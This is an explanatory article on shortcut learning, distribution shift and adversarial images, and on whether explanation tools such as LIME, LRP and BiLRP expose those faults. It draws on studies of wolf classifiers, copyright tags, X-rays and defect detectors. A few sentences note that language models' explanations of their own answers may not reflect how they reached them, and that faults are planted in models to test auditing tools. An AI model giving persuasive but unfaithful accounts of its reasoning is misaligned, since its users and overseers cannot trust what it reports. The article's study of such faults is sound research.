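# When machine-learning models fail on unexpected or conflicting inputs, and whether explanation tools reveal it

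## Unfamiliar, hostile and contradictory inputs, and what explanation tools report

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To build an image classifier, engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible on average. The engineers then measure accuracy on a test set, a portion of the pictures kept out of training. If the accuracy is high enough, they put the model into use.

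Image classifiers that did well in testing have failed on pictures from a different hospital and on pictures altered to fool them, and language models can go wrong when two documents disagree. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs change in ways that should not matter, or in ways that never came up in training. Explanation tools are methods that report what a model's output depends on or what its internal state represents. Part of their appeal is that they might expose a lack of robustness before anyone relies on the model. Experiments can test whether they do, but understanding those experiments requires some idea of how the failures arise.

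### Why a shortcut passes the test

A model might be asked to sort 1,000 bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In 950 of them the background matches the label, as with a duck on a lake or a sparrow in the woods, and in the other 50 it conflicts. A model that uses only the background would classify 950 correctly, but it would do very badly on collections where the background usually conflicts with the label.

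| Test images | Model that reads only the background | Model that reads only the bird, perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 photographs (950 agree, 50 conflict) | 95% | 100% |
| An even mix (half agree, half conflict) | 50% | 100% |
| Conflicting photographs only | 0% | 100% |

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Shortcuts are also called spurious correlations or, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, the Clever Hans effect. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut as carrying information about the label beyond the real signal during training, but none once the model is in use.

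If an incidental cue always matches the intended feature in the training data, training can't separate the two. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and when the researchers moved the objects, its performance dropped to random guessing. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, which explains the same experiment, points out that shape and position were equally valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to use the one people would. People choose shape because of what they already know about stars and moons, which wasn't in the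 data.

The test set does not help, because engineers usually make it by splitting one collection at random. Whatever tied position to shape in the training half ties them in the test half too. In the bird example, the model that relies on the background does lose five points, but an engineer who sees 95% has no perfect model to compare it with and will probably blame the errors on blurry photographs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) demonstrates the problem by training several models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. It also warns that a model can score well on unfamiliar data by accident, so one harder test is not conclusive.

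A model that relies on the background gets the 50 conflicting photographs wrong, so average error slightly favours relying on the bird. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) notes that a learner can exploit such examples to avoid the shortcut. In practice, there are often too few of them for this to work.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a real version of the bird example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the training birds matched their surroundings. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. After a single pass through the data, a standard network averaged 93.8% accuracy on test images but only 6.7% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is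 close to the pure background reader in the table. After full training, it averaged 97.3% and reached 60.0% on the worst combination. By then it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had most likely memorised many of these exceptions individually, which eliminates training error as effectively as learning to recognise waterbirds but doesn't help with new images.

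So models seem to learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a simple two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit is informative alone, while a third bit matches the label in nearly every example. The network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the agreeing examples by a wide margin, they generate little further error, so learning slows down and the true rule stays suppressed. As the inputs grow longer and conflicting examples become vanishingly rare, accuracy tends to 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the third bit been absent. If conflicting examples keep a constant share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar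 have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it never drops the shortcut. Training is therefore biased towards the shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the true rule.

### Inputs that change, and inputs that somebody changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it meets in use. Sometimes the inputs change but their link with the label holds, as when photos come from a new camera or show a species of duck that was missing from the training data. Sometimes the link itself changes, as when a water background goes with waterbirds 95% of the time in the training data but half the time in the new data. Both changes can happen at once. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) lists what may differ when a model moves from one population or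 hospital to another, including the patients, how common the outcome is, and how staff take measurements and annotate records.

The kind of shift affects which models fail. New inputs can lower the accuracy of any model, even one that uses no shortcuts, because it has to extrapolate. A broken link between a cue and the label lowers the accuracy of only the models that relied on that cue. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital could come from either kind of shift, which is one reason people use explanation tools at that point.

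An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these examples at least partly to shortcut learning, because the alterations change highly predictive patterns that the network uses but people do not see. They also describe an attack as a test of a particular model on the unfamiliar data that is worst for it. Unlike ordinary distribution shift, an attack is a deliberate search for failures, using mathematics that exploits the model's sensitivities. A low error rate on natural pictures therefore offers little protection against it.

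### Three kinds of conflict

In an image of a duck in a wood, the background is a shortcut that conflicts with the real signal, the duck itself. Geirhos and colleagues used a similar conflict, a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label an elephant. Such images have a right answer, and experimenters like them because the output also shows which cue the model followed. An ordinary photograph of a cat can't show this because its shape and texture both indicate a cat.

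Contradictory evidence within one input is a different problem. Suppose a language model receives two documents, one dating a company's founding to 1998 and the other to 2001. Both are the sort of evidence the model ought to use, not shortcuts, and the best response may be to report the conflict. Anyone grading the model must first decide what counts as good behaviour, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

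Training data can also contain contradictions even when no single example looks odd, as when two laboratories test the same molecule and get opposite results. If a molecule appears three times with the label "toxic" and once with "safe", the best output under the usual measures of error is a 75% probability of "toxic", which matches none of the four labels. Many teams remove such disagreements before training. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict the properties of drugs, settled repeated yes-or-no measurements by majority vote and discarded exact ties. This policy is sensible, but it means that no tool that examines the finished model could reveal that the laboratories disagreed.

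### Training for robustness, and where it stops working

If minimising average error is what lets shortcuts in, the obvious remedy is to minimise something else. Sagawa and colleagues divided their training images into the four combinations of bird and background and trained the network on whichever combination was currently doing worst. Ordinary training looks for the model that minimises the average loss (a numerical measure of error) over all examples. Theirs looks for the model that minimises

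max over groups *g* of (average loss within group *g*).

Worst-group training alone raised accuracy on the worst bird group from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on a second dataset, of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. A network that already fits every training image has no worst group left to improve. The researchers therefore added a strong penalty on the size of the network's internal weights to stop it from fitting every image. With that penalty, accuracy on the rare birds in the worst group fell to 21.3% under ordinary training but reached 84.6% under worst-group training.

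That success depended on the researchers knowing what the shortcut was, having a background label for every training image, and having some conflicting examples in the training data, though only 56 in the smallest group. Even under these conditions, the protection can be narrow. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the worst-group accuracy of one existing method, PDE, fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

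Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contain nothing like the new inputs. They studied models that drug developers use, before paying for laboratory work, to predict how the body will absorb, distribute, break down and excrete a molecule, and whether it will do harm. As a control, they took the usual precaution in testing, which is to hold out whole families of molecules that share a core structure. Then, keeping the proportions the same, they held out the families that were furthest from the rest and had the fewest close neighbours. The median rise in error across six prediction tasks was 87.0%.

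The worst case was predicting whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random molecule that passes above a random one that does not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It fell from 0.879 to 0.409 on unfamiliar molecules, which is worse than guessing. From the least to the most unusual fifth of these molecules, the share that actually pass fell from 65% to 14%, while the model's average predicted probability of passing rose from 71% to 91%. A larger network that works directly on the molecular structure scored 0.659, which is better than guessing but still well below its 0.888 on the control.

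The researchers then tried four robust objectives, including a worst-group objective and one they designed themselves. None changed the average error by more than 0.35%, and the uncertainty interval for each change included zero. Their explanation is that a penalty can protect performance only under conditions that the training data represent. These objectives put extra weight on the hardest training molecules or groups of molecules. The held-out molecules belonged to no group in the training data, so they added nothing to the objective, whatever the weighting.

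The experiment has limits. The main model was tiny, with 64 internal units, the strength of each penalty was fixed in advance, and only one of the four objectives was tested on the larger network. Another objective may do better, and large pretrained models remain untested in this setting. But the reason for the failure does not depend on model size, and it suggests that the solution is more varied data. To collect the right data, engineers have to know what is missing, which explanation tools are supposed to show them.

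### What the tools report

There are six main families.

- An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output, usually shown as a heat map over the picture or the text.
- A concept test measures how sensitive a prediction is to an idea that the user names in advance, such as "stripes" or "water"; the best-known version is TCAV, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes.
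- A ranking of training examples traces a prediction back to the examples that influenced it most, in the definition of *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025).
- Generated counterfactual images are altered versions of a picture that lead the model to a different prediction, and the alteration points to what mattered.
- Readings of activations interpret the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input, either by testing whether they encode some property or by translating them into words.
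- A model's own account of itself is what a language model writes when somebody asks it to explain its answer.

Some explanation tools, called black-box tools, need only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools also need the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to a model often do not provide. Asking a model to explain itself is a black-box method that takes almost no work, whereas reading its activations is a white-box method that can take a great deal.

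The families also differ in what they can establish. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that attribution maps indicate which parts of the input matter but not how the model uses them, and that different attribution methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction. A reading of activations may show that a network encodes "water" somewhere without showing that the answer depends on it. To establish that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

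### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating an explanation's plausibility, or whether it convinces people, from its faithfulness, or whether it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. If an attribution map for the background-reading classifier highlights the duck, people will find it convincing even though it is wrong about the model. A map that highlights the lake is correct, but it looks like a malfunction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reasonable-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how the model produced the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

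People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because they would need to understand the model well enough not to need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model more when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model works.

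The problem is more serious with language models because they write so well. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) cites several studies that cast doubt on whether models' explanations of their own decisions reflect how they reach them.

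An explanation needs a test that it could fail, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues for tools that put activations into words. The simplest is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of the input and measures whether the output changes. For example, the test could keep the duck but replace the lake with a wood, then check whether "waterbird" changes to "landbird". The result is usually a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use and kind of input, not whether it is faithful without exception.

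### Four questions for any tool

The lake-and-wood test uses no explanation tool, and an engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the background can run it in an afternoon. This weakens the case for explanation tools and is why a striking heat map shows so little about a tool's value. To judge that value, one has to ask whether the tool can find a fault nobody suspected, whether it can confirm a suspected fault, whether it raises false alarms, and whether it adds anything to testing the model directly.

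Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the first three into measurements. They used planted faults, which experimenters build into a model so that they know the correct explanation, and trained sound models for comparison. Suppose the fault is reliance on a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. The faulty model's explanation of a tagged image confirms a suspicion if it points at the tag. A user who doesn't suspect the fault has only ordinary, untagged images to look at, so the faulty model's explanations give a warning only if they differ visibly from a sound model's. A false alarm occurs when a sound model's explanation of a tagged image looks as though the model relied on the tag.

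Explanation tools would be most valuable for finding faults nobody suspects, since nobody builds a test for a problem they have not thought of. Barez and colleagues also find the best argument for looking inside models in such faults, because two models can give identical outputs on every test input even when only one relies on a shortcut, and no score on that test will distinguish them. False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get. A tool that flags every model will catch every fault, but engineers will rightly start ignoring its warnings.

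Researchers test explanation tools directly by measuring uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with a tool than without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this by comparing a predictor that has the tool with a baseline predictor that lacks it. *Pando* (2026) warns that when careful questioning alone could have revealed a behaviour, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may only mean that the people or programs using it asked better questions. The baseline investigator therefore has to make a serious effort to find the behaviour without the tool.

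Scoring explanation tools requires a known right answer, which planted faults supply. But experimenters usually plant these faults in language models through brief, narrow extra training, and *Would this change your answer?* reports that results can vary significantly with how that training was done. It also reports that it is unclear whether uplift measured on planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

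## Image classifiers that relied on snow, logos and copyright tags

In one of the best-known demonstrations of an explanation tool, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

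The study tested whether 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, would notice that the classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. Each student saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered again after seeing the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a tool that marks the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

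| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the faulty classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study is weaker evidence than it may seem. Twelve students had already thought of the snow after seeing ten photographs without explanations, and the two mistakes in that set strongly hinted at it. Those twelve also guessed at other cues, and the explanations made the students much surer that snow was the one that mattered. No comparison group looked at the photographs again without the explanations, so some of the improvement may come from having more time to think. The study also did not include a reliable classifier that ignored the background, so it does not show how many students would have wrongly blamed the background.

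The same paper contains a less famous case that is better evidence, because nobody planted the fault. A classifier trained on a long-used collection of old newsgroup messages separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, scoring 94% on held-out messages. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words, then tested both on web pages about the two subjects. The original scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, although the original had scored higher on the newsgroup test set, at 94.0% against 88.6%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, whereas they would have picked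 the worse one if they had gone by the newsgroup test scores.

### Three ways to compute a heat map

A gradient map is the simplest kind of attribution map. A neural network is a mathematical function, so a program can calculate how fast its output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient for that pixel. To draw the map, the program runs the picture through the network, takes the score for one class, calculates that score's gradient for every pixel and shows large values as bright spots. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe the map as showing how much the prediction could change for images very close to the original.

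A gradient map shows the effect of small changes to an image, so it can miss what the network relied on. If a network is already certain that a picture shows a wolf, slightly darkening a snowy pixel may have almost no effect, even if the snow is the whole reason for the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, which makes it hard to interpret.

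LIME makes much larger changes. It works as follows:

1. A program divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the picture and hides a random selection of patches in each, usually by painting them over in a flat colour.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original.
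5. It fits a linear model, in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount, to the recorded probabilities.

The fitting step chooses the amounts that minimise

sum over copies of (weight of the copy) × (classifier's probability − linear model's prediction)²,

with a limit on how many patches may have a non-zero amount. Suppose a picture has only two patches, an animal and some snow. The probability of "wolf" is 0.90 for the full picture, 0.85 with the animal hidden, 0.20 with the snow hidden and 0.15 with both hidden. A linear model fits these four numbers exactly if it starts at 0.15 and adds 0.70 for the snow and 0.05 for the animal. LIME would highlight the snow.

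LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, but its results on images depend on the colour it uses to cover hidden patches. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, observed that LIME normally uses each patch's average colour, which leaves snow still looking like snow. They took a husky photograph that a different network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and hid every patch except the most important one. The probability was still 77% when they used average colours, but only 9% when they used black. LIME's linear model can also mislead. Also leaving the second most important patch visible raised the 77% by only four points, although LIME had given that patch a score of about 0.3, because the two neighbouring patches carried much the same information.

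Sokol and Flach's result shows that LIME's settings matter. They think it also casts doubt on the role of snow in the wolf example, but it does not refute that example, because nobody had trained the network they examined to rely on snow. Also, if painting over snow leaves something that still looks like snow, LIME should tend to underestimate the snow's importance rather than exaggerate it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is a white-box method. It begins with the network's output score and passes that score backwards one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. A network consists of neurons, small units that add up weighted inputs from the layer below. At each neuron, LRP divides the score that has arrived, called its relevance, among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If two inputs contributed 2 and 3 to a neuron whose relevance is 10, the first receives 10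 × 2/5 = 4 and the second 10 × 3/5 = 6. An input that feeds several neurons adds up its shares:

relevance of input *i* = sum over neurons *j* of (contribution of *i* to *j* ÷ all contributions to *j*) × relevance of *j*.

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Practical versions treat positive and negative contributions differently, or add a small constant to keep the division from producing enormous numbers when contributions nearly cancel. The user's choice among these rules can affect the map.

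The same small neuron shows why a gradient map can disagree with the other two. Suppose the contribution of 2 came from an input of 1 with a weight of 2, and the contribution of 3 from an input of 3 with a weight of 1. The gradient is the weight, so a gradient map ranks the first input higher, at 2 against 1. LRP ranks the second higher, and so would LIME, because hiding the second input lowers the output by 3 and hiding the first lowers it by only 2. Both rankings are valid, because a small change to the first input would affect the output more, but the second input contributed more to this output.

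*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of map on a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Good players dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through it. As the network's strategy changed during training, LRP assigned increasing relevance to the tunnel. The gradient maps never responded to the tunnel, and they highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself.

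### Clever Hans and the copyright tag

Clever Hans, a horse who became a scientific sensation around 1900 for apparently doing arithmetic, got his answers by watching his trainer's reactions. The answers were correct, so testing him on more sums of the same kind would only have strengthened his reputation. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that researchers were still designing animal experiments in which the person who sets up the choice also watches the animal choose, and may give it cues. In machine learning, a Clever Hans predictor is a model that relies on a shortcut.

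PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs, labelled with 20 kinds of object, that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In the standard example, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two of these classifiers, a deep neural network and an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier summarises the local patterns of light and dark in each region of a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

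The LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and its rider, but for the Fisher vector classifier, the brightest area in one horse picture was the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the collection's makers had downloaded the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark, and for many years neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed them.

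When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled the picture as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output. These counterfactual tests on a few examples confirm what the heat map suggested, but they do not measure how often the classifier relied on the tag across the whole collection.

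Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag cannot explain the whole score. To find out what else the classifier used, Lapuschkin and colleagues designed a procedure called SpRAy. It computes an LRP map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person can review a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The horse maps fell into four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The classifier also recognised boats mostly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

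The network seemed to have none of these faults, probably because it had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with several kinds of horse-like animals. Then the researchers ran SpRAy on its heat maps for aeroplanes and found an unusual group. The network accepted only square pictures, so the engineers had extended other pictures to a square by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue, which the network had learned to associate with the aeroplane label. Changing how the strips were made strongly affected its output. The team had earlier checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the problem.

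Finding the padding was more impressive than finding the copyright tags. A careful person could have spotted the tags by looking through the horse pictures, but the team's own software had added the blue strips of padding, and the network that relied on them had already passed one inspection with the same kind of heat map. The tool revealed the problem only when it searched the maps systematically.

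### When shape and texture disagree

Heat maps have difficulty separating cues that occupy the same place. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour covers the whole photograph, so hiding patches cannot reveal that the model relies on it. Similarly, if LIME or LRP highlights a cat, the network may be using its shape or the texture of its fur, and the heat map does not show which.

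Geirhos and colleagues used a picture of a cat with elephant skin, which can show whether a network relies on shape or texture without any explanation tool. Standard networks classified it by texture. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* connects this preference to poor performance on distorted pictures and to weaker object detection. Geirhos and colleagues also reported in a 2019 paper that making networks rely more on shape improved both accuracy and robustness.

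Images in which shape and texture indicate different objects are a cleaner test than a heat map, but someone had to think of comparing shape with texture before making them. The method would have revealed the reliance on copyright tags only if someone had already thought of pasting one onto a picture of a car.

### Faults that spread from a shared model

The wolf and horse classifiers were trained on images labelled for one task. Many later models are first trained on large collections without such labels, and engineers then build many small classifiers on top of them. The shared model converts each picture into a list of numbers, which is the only information the small classifiers receive about it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from a Berlin research institute, calls such shared models a single point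 of failure. If a shared model encodes the caption on an image more strongly than the lung, every diagnostic tool built on it has the same weakness.

There is no class score to explain at this stage, so Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. The similarity is a dot product, which multiplies the two representations number by number and adds up the results. BiLRP divides each number among the parts of its own picture, then multiplies the contributions from one picture by those from the other. Suppose one number is 5 for the first X-ray, with 4 coming from a printed label and 1 from the lungs, and the matching number is 4 for the second, with 3 from the label and 1 from the lungs. Their product is 20, of which 12 comes from the two labels, 1 from the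 lungs in both pictures, and 7 from pairing the label in one picture with the lungs in the other.

| | Label in second X-ray (3) | Lungs in second X-ray (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Label in first X-ray (4)** | 12 | 4 |
| **Lungs in first X-ray (1)** | 3 | 1 |

Matching labels account for 12 of the 20, and matching lungs for 1. BiLRP adds up such tables for all the numbers in the representation, then draws lines between the parts of the two pictures that contribute most.

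**COVID-19 X-rays.** They first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP (OpenAI's model for matching pictures to captions) trained further on medical images. For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, BiLRP's lines connected text on the images rather than the lungs. The model correctly matched the X-rays, but for a reason unrelated to the disease.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations to detect COVID-19. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, when positive X-rays were scarce, they combined a large hospital collection with no COVID-19 cases and a smaller public collection from GitHub with both positive and negative cases. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the hospital images, but on the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative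 cases.

That 40% is 10 of 25 test images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%. Most of the negative training images came from the hospital and had markings in the upper right corner, which LRP maps suggest the classifier counted as evidence against COVID-19. The negative images from GitHub did not have those markings in the same place, so the classifier lacked that evidence when it judged them. This explanation fits the pattern of errors well, but it is inferred from maps and subgroups, not from erasing the text from the X-rays and running the classifier again.

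The evidence for CLIP itself is better. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and it scored 85.0% on 400 test pictures. They then pasted a similar logo onto every picture, without changing the trucks, so that the logo no longer helped identify garbage trucks. Accuracy fell to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the errors were other trucks mislabeled as garbage trucks. For three other models, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and this mistake made up less than 15% of the errors. The drop for CLIP is modest, but it is hard to explain why so many of the errors were "garbage truck" except by the logo.

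To repair the classifier, the researchers looked in an early layer of the shared model, CLIP, and deleted the channels that reacted most strongly to text. Deleting one channel raised accuracy on the pictures with logos to 83.8%. Deleting five raised it to 85.0%, with 85.2% on the original pictures. When they deleted 20, accuracy fell to 81.2% on both sets.

A third experiment, on photographs of fish, gave more ambiguous results. ImageNet's pictures of certain species often show an angler holding the catch, and BiLRP indicated that CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all matched such pictures by the person. (SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by recognising differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture, and a person in the middle makes the copies easier to match.) When the researchers tested only pictures with people in them, balanced so that a person's presence no longer favoured some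 species, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. But SimCLR did just as badly, at 78.4%, on pictures without people. Only Barlow Twins was clearly worse when people were present. However, more than 70% of each model's errors named one of the six species that people most often appear with, compared with 55.4% for a network trained with labels. Both models likely rely on people to some extent, though this probably does not explain all of SimCLR's drop.

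**Manufacturing defects.** Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector, D2Neighbors, that learns from pictures of defect-free products. It gives each new picture an anomaly score based on how far its pixels are from those of the most similar training pictures, and flags a defect if the score is above a threshold. They kept the five products on which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

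Pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but part of every score came from the background. To see why, the researchers inserted a step that converts the picture into frequencies and back, which leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to coarse and fine detail separately. Much of the background's contribution came from high frequencies, the fine pixel-to-pixel variation such as wood grain and single bristles.

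To test this, the researchers replaced the crude method used to shrink the original pictures, which leaves a lot of pixel noise, with a better one that smooths the noise out. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The noise had been adding to every picture's score, and without it many defective products no longer reached the threshold. A factory that upgraded its image software in this way would have missed more defects. The more sophisticated PatchCore detector, which compares features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, also lost accuracy, especially on toothbrushes.

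This time the fix was to blur images before they reached the detector, in both training and use, so that it never learned to depend on the fine detail. The results below use the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Model and change | Original pictures | Changed pictures | Changed pictures after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, logo on every truck (accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
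| D2Neighbors, smoother resizing (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, smoother resizing (F1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The repairs are stronger evidence for the explanations than the heat maps are. Removing the model's access to the logo and the fine detail restored its performance, which should not have happened if those features had not mattered. Both repairs also changed the underlying model rather than individual classifiers, which is preferable when many tools share a fault. Kauffmann and colleagues reported no such repair for the X-ray or fish classifiers.

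### How much the researchers already suspected

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow because they had introduced it themselves. Nobody had suspected the copyright tags or the blue strips, so those cases were discoveries. Tags are also unusually easy to recognise on a heat map, because a bright spot in a corner, far from the horse, probably means the classifier is relying on something other than the horse.

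Kauffmann and colleagues could draw on earlier findings. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee had already found COVID-19 detectors that read the markings on chest X-rays, and earlier work on networks trained with labels had found the problem with the garbage-truck logo. Kauffmann and colleagues could also find the 40% false-positive rate without an explanation tool, by calculating accuracy separately for each source of X-rays. They rightly reply that BiLRP worked without records of where each X-ray came from, and such records are often missing. Still, it is unclear how quickly someone unaware of the problem would have recognized a serious fault from lines connecting two pieces of text.

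The defect detector is a better argument for explanation tools, because few engineers would think to test whether cleaner pictures make inspection worse. But the ordinary pixel maps showed only that the background contributed to the detector's output. A second analysis identified fine detail as the cause, and someone had to decide to look at frequencies.

These studies also have a selection problem. Researchers publish the heat maps that led them to a fault, but seldom count the highlighted areas that turned out to be harmless or the faults that nobody noticed. Later blinded tests with planted faults were designed to measure both. Until then, the evidence supported only the weaker conclusion that a heat map can suggest an experiment worth running.

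### Altered images in late 2026

Image classifiers still fail on altered pictures. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) describes an automated way to produce pictures that differ visibly from a test set but still show the same object. A language model starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and adds a companion, an unusual property or a new setting. A filter discards captions that read unnaturally, an image generator draws the rest, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The program then keeps the picture that causes the largest error in a fairly weak classifier and repeats the process. After three rounds, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup in front of a pond, with tiny planets circling it.

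Accuracy fell by about 45% across image-classification benchmarks. In one comparison of four ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy was 77.0% after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Generated pictures without the edits lowered accuracy by at most about 1%, so the use of artificial pictures explains little of the drop. Extra training against adversarial examples, or against common kinds of distribution shift, gave no significant improvement.

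The researchers also tested eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, from families such as Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Their accuracy fell by about 23%, and by 41% in the worst case. The eight included no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the results do not show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform. Several of the image classifiers are also years old, though engineers still use them widely.

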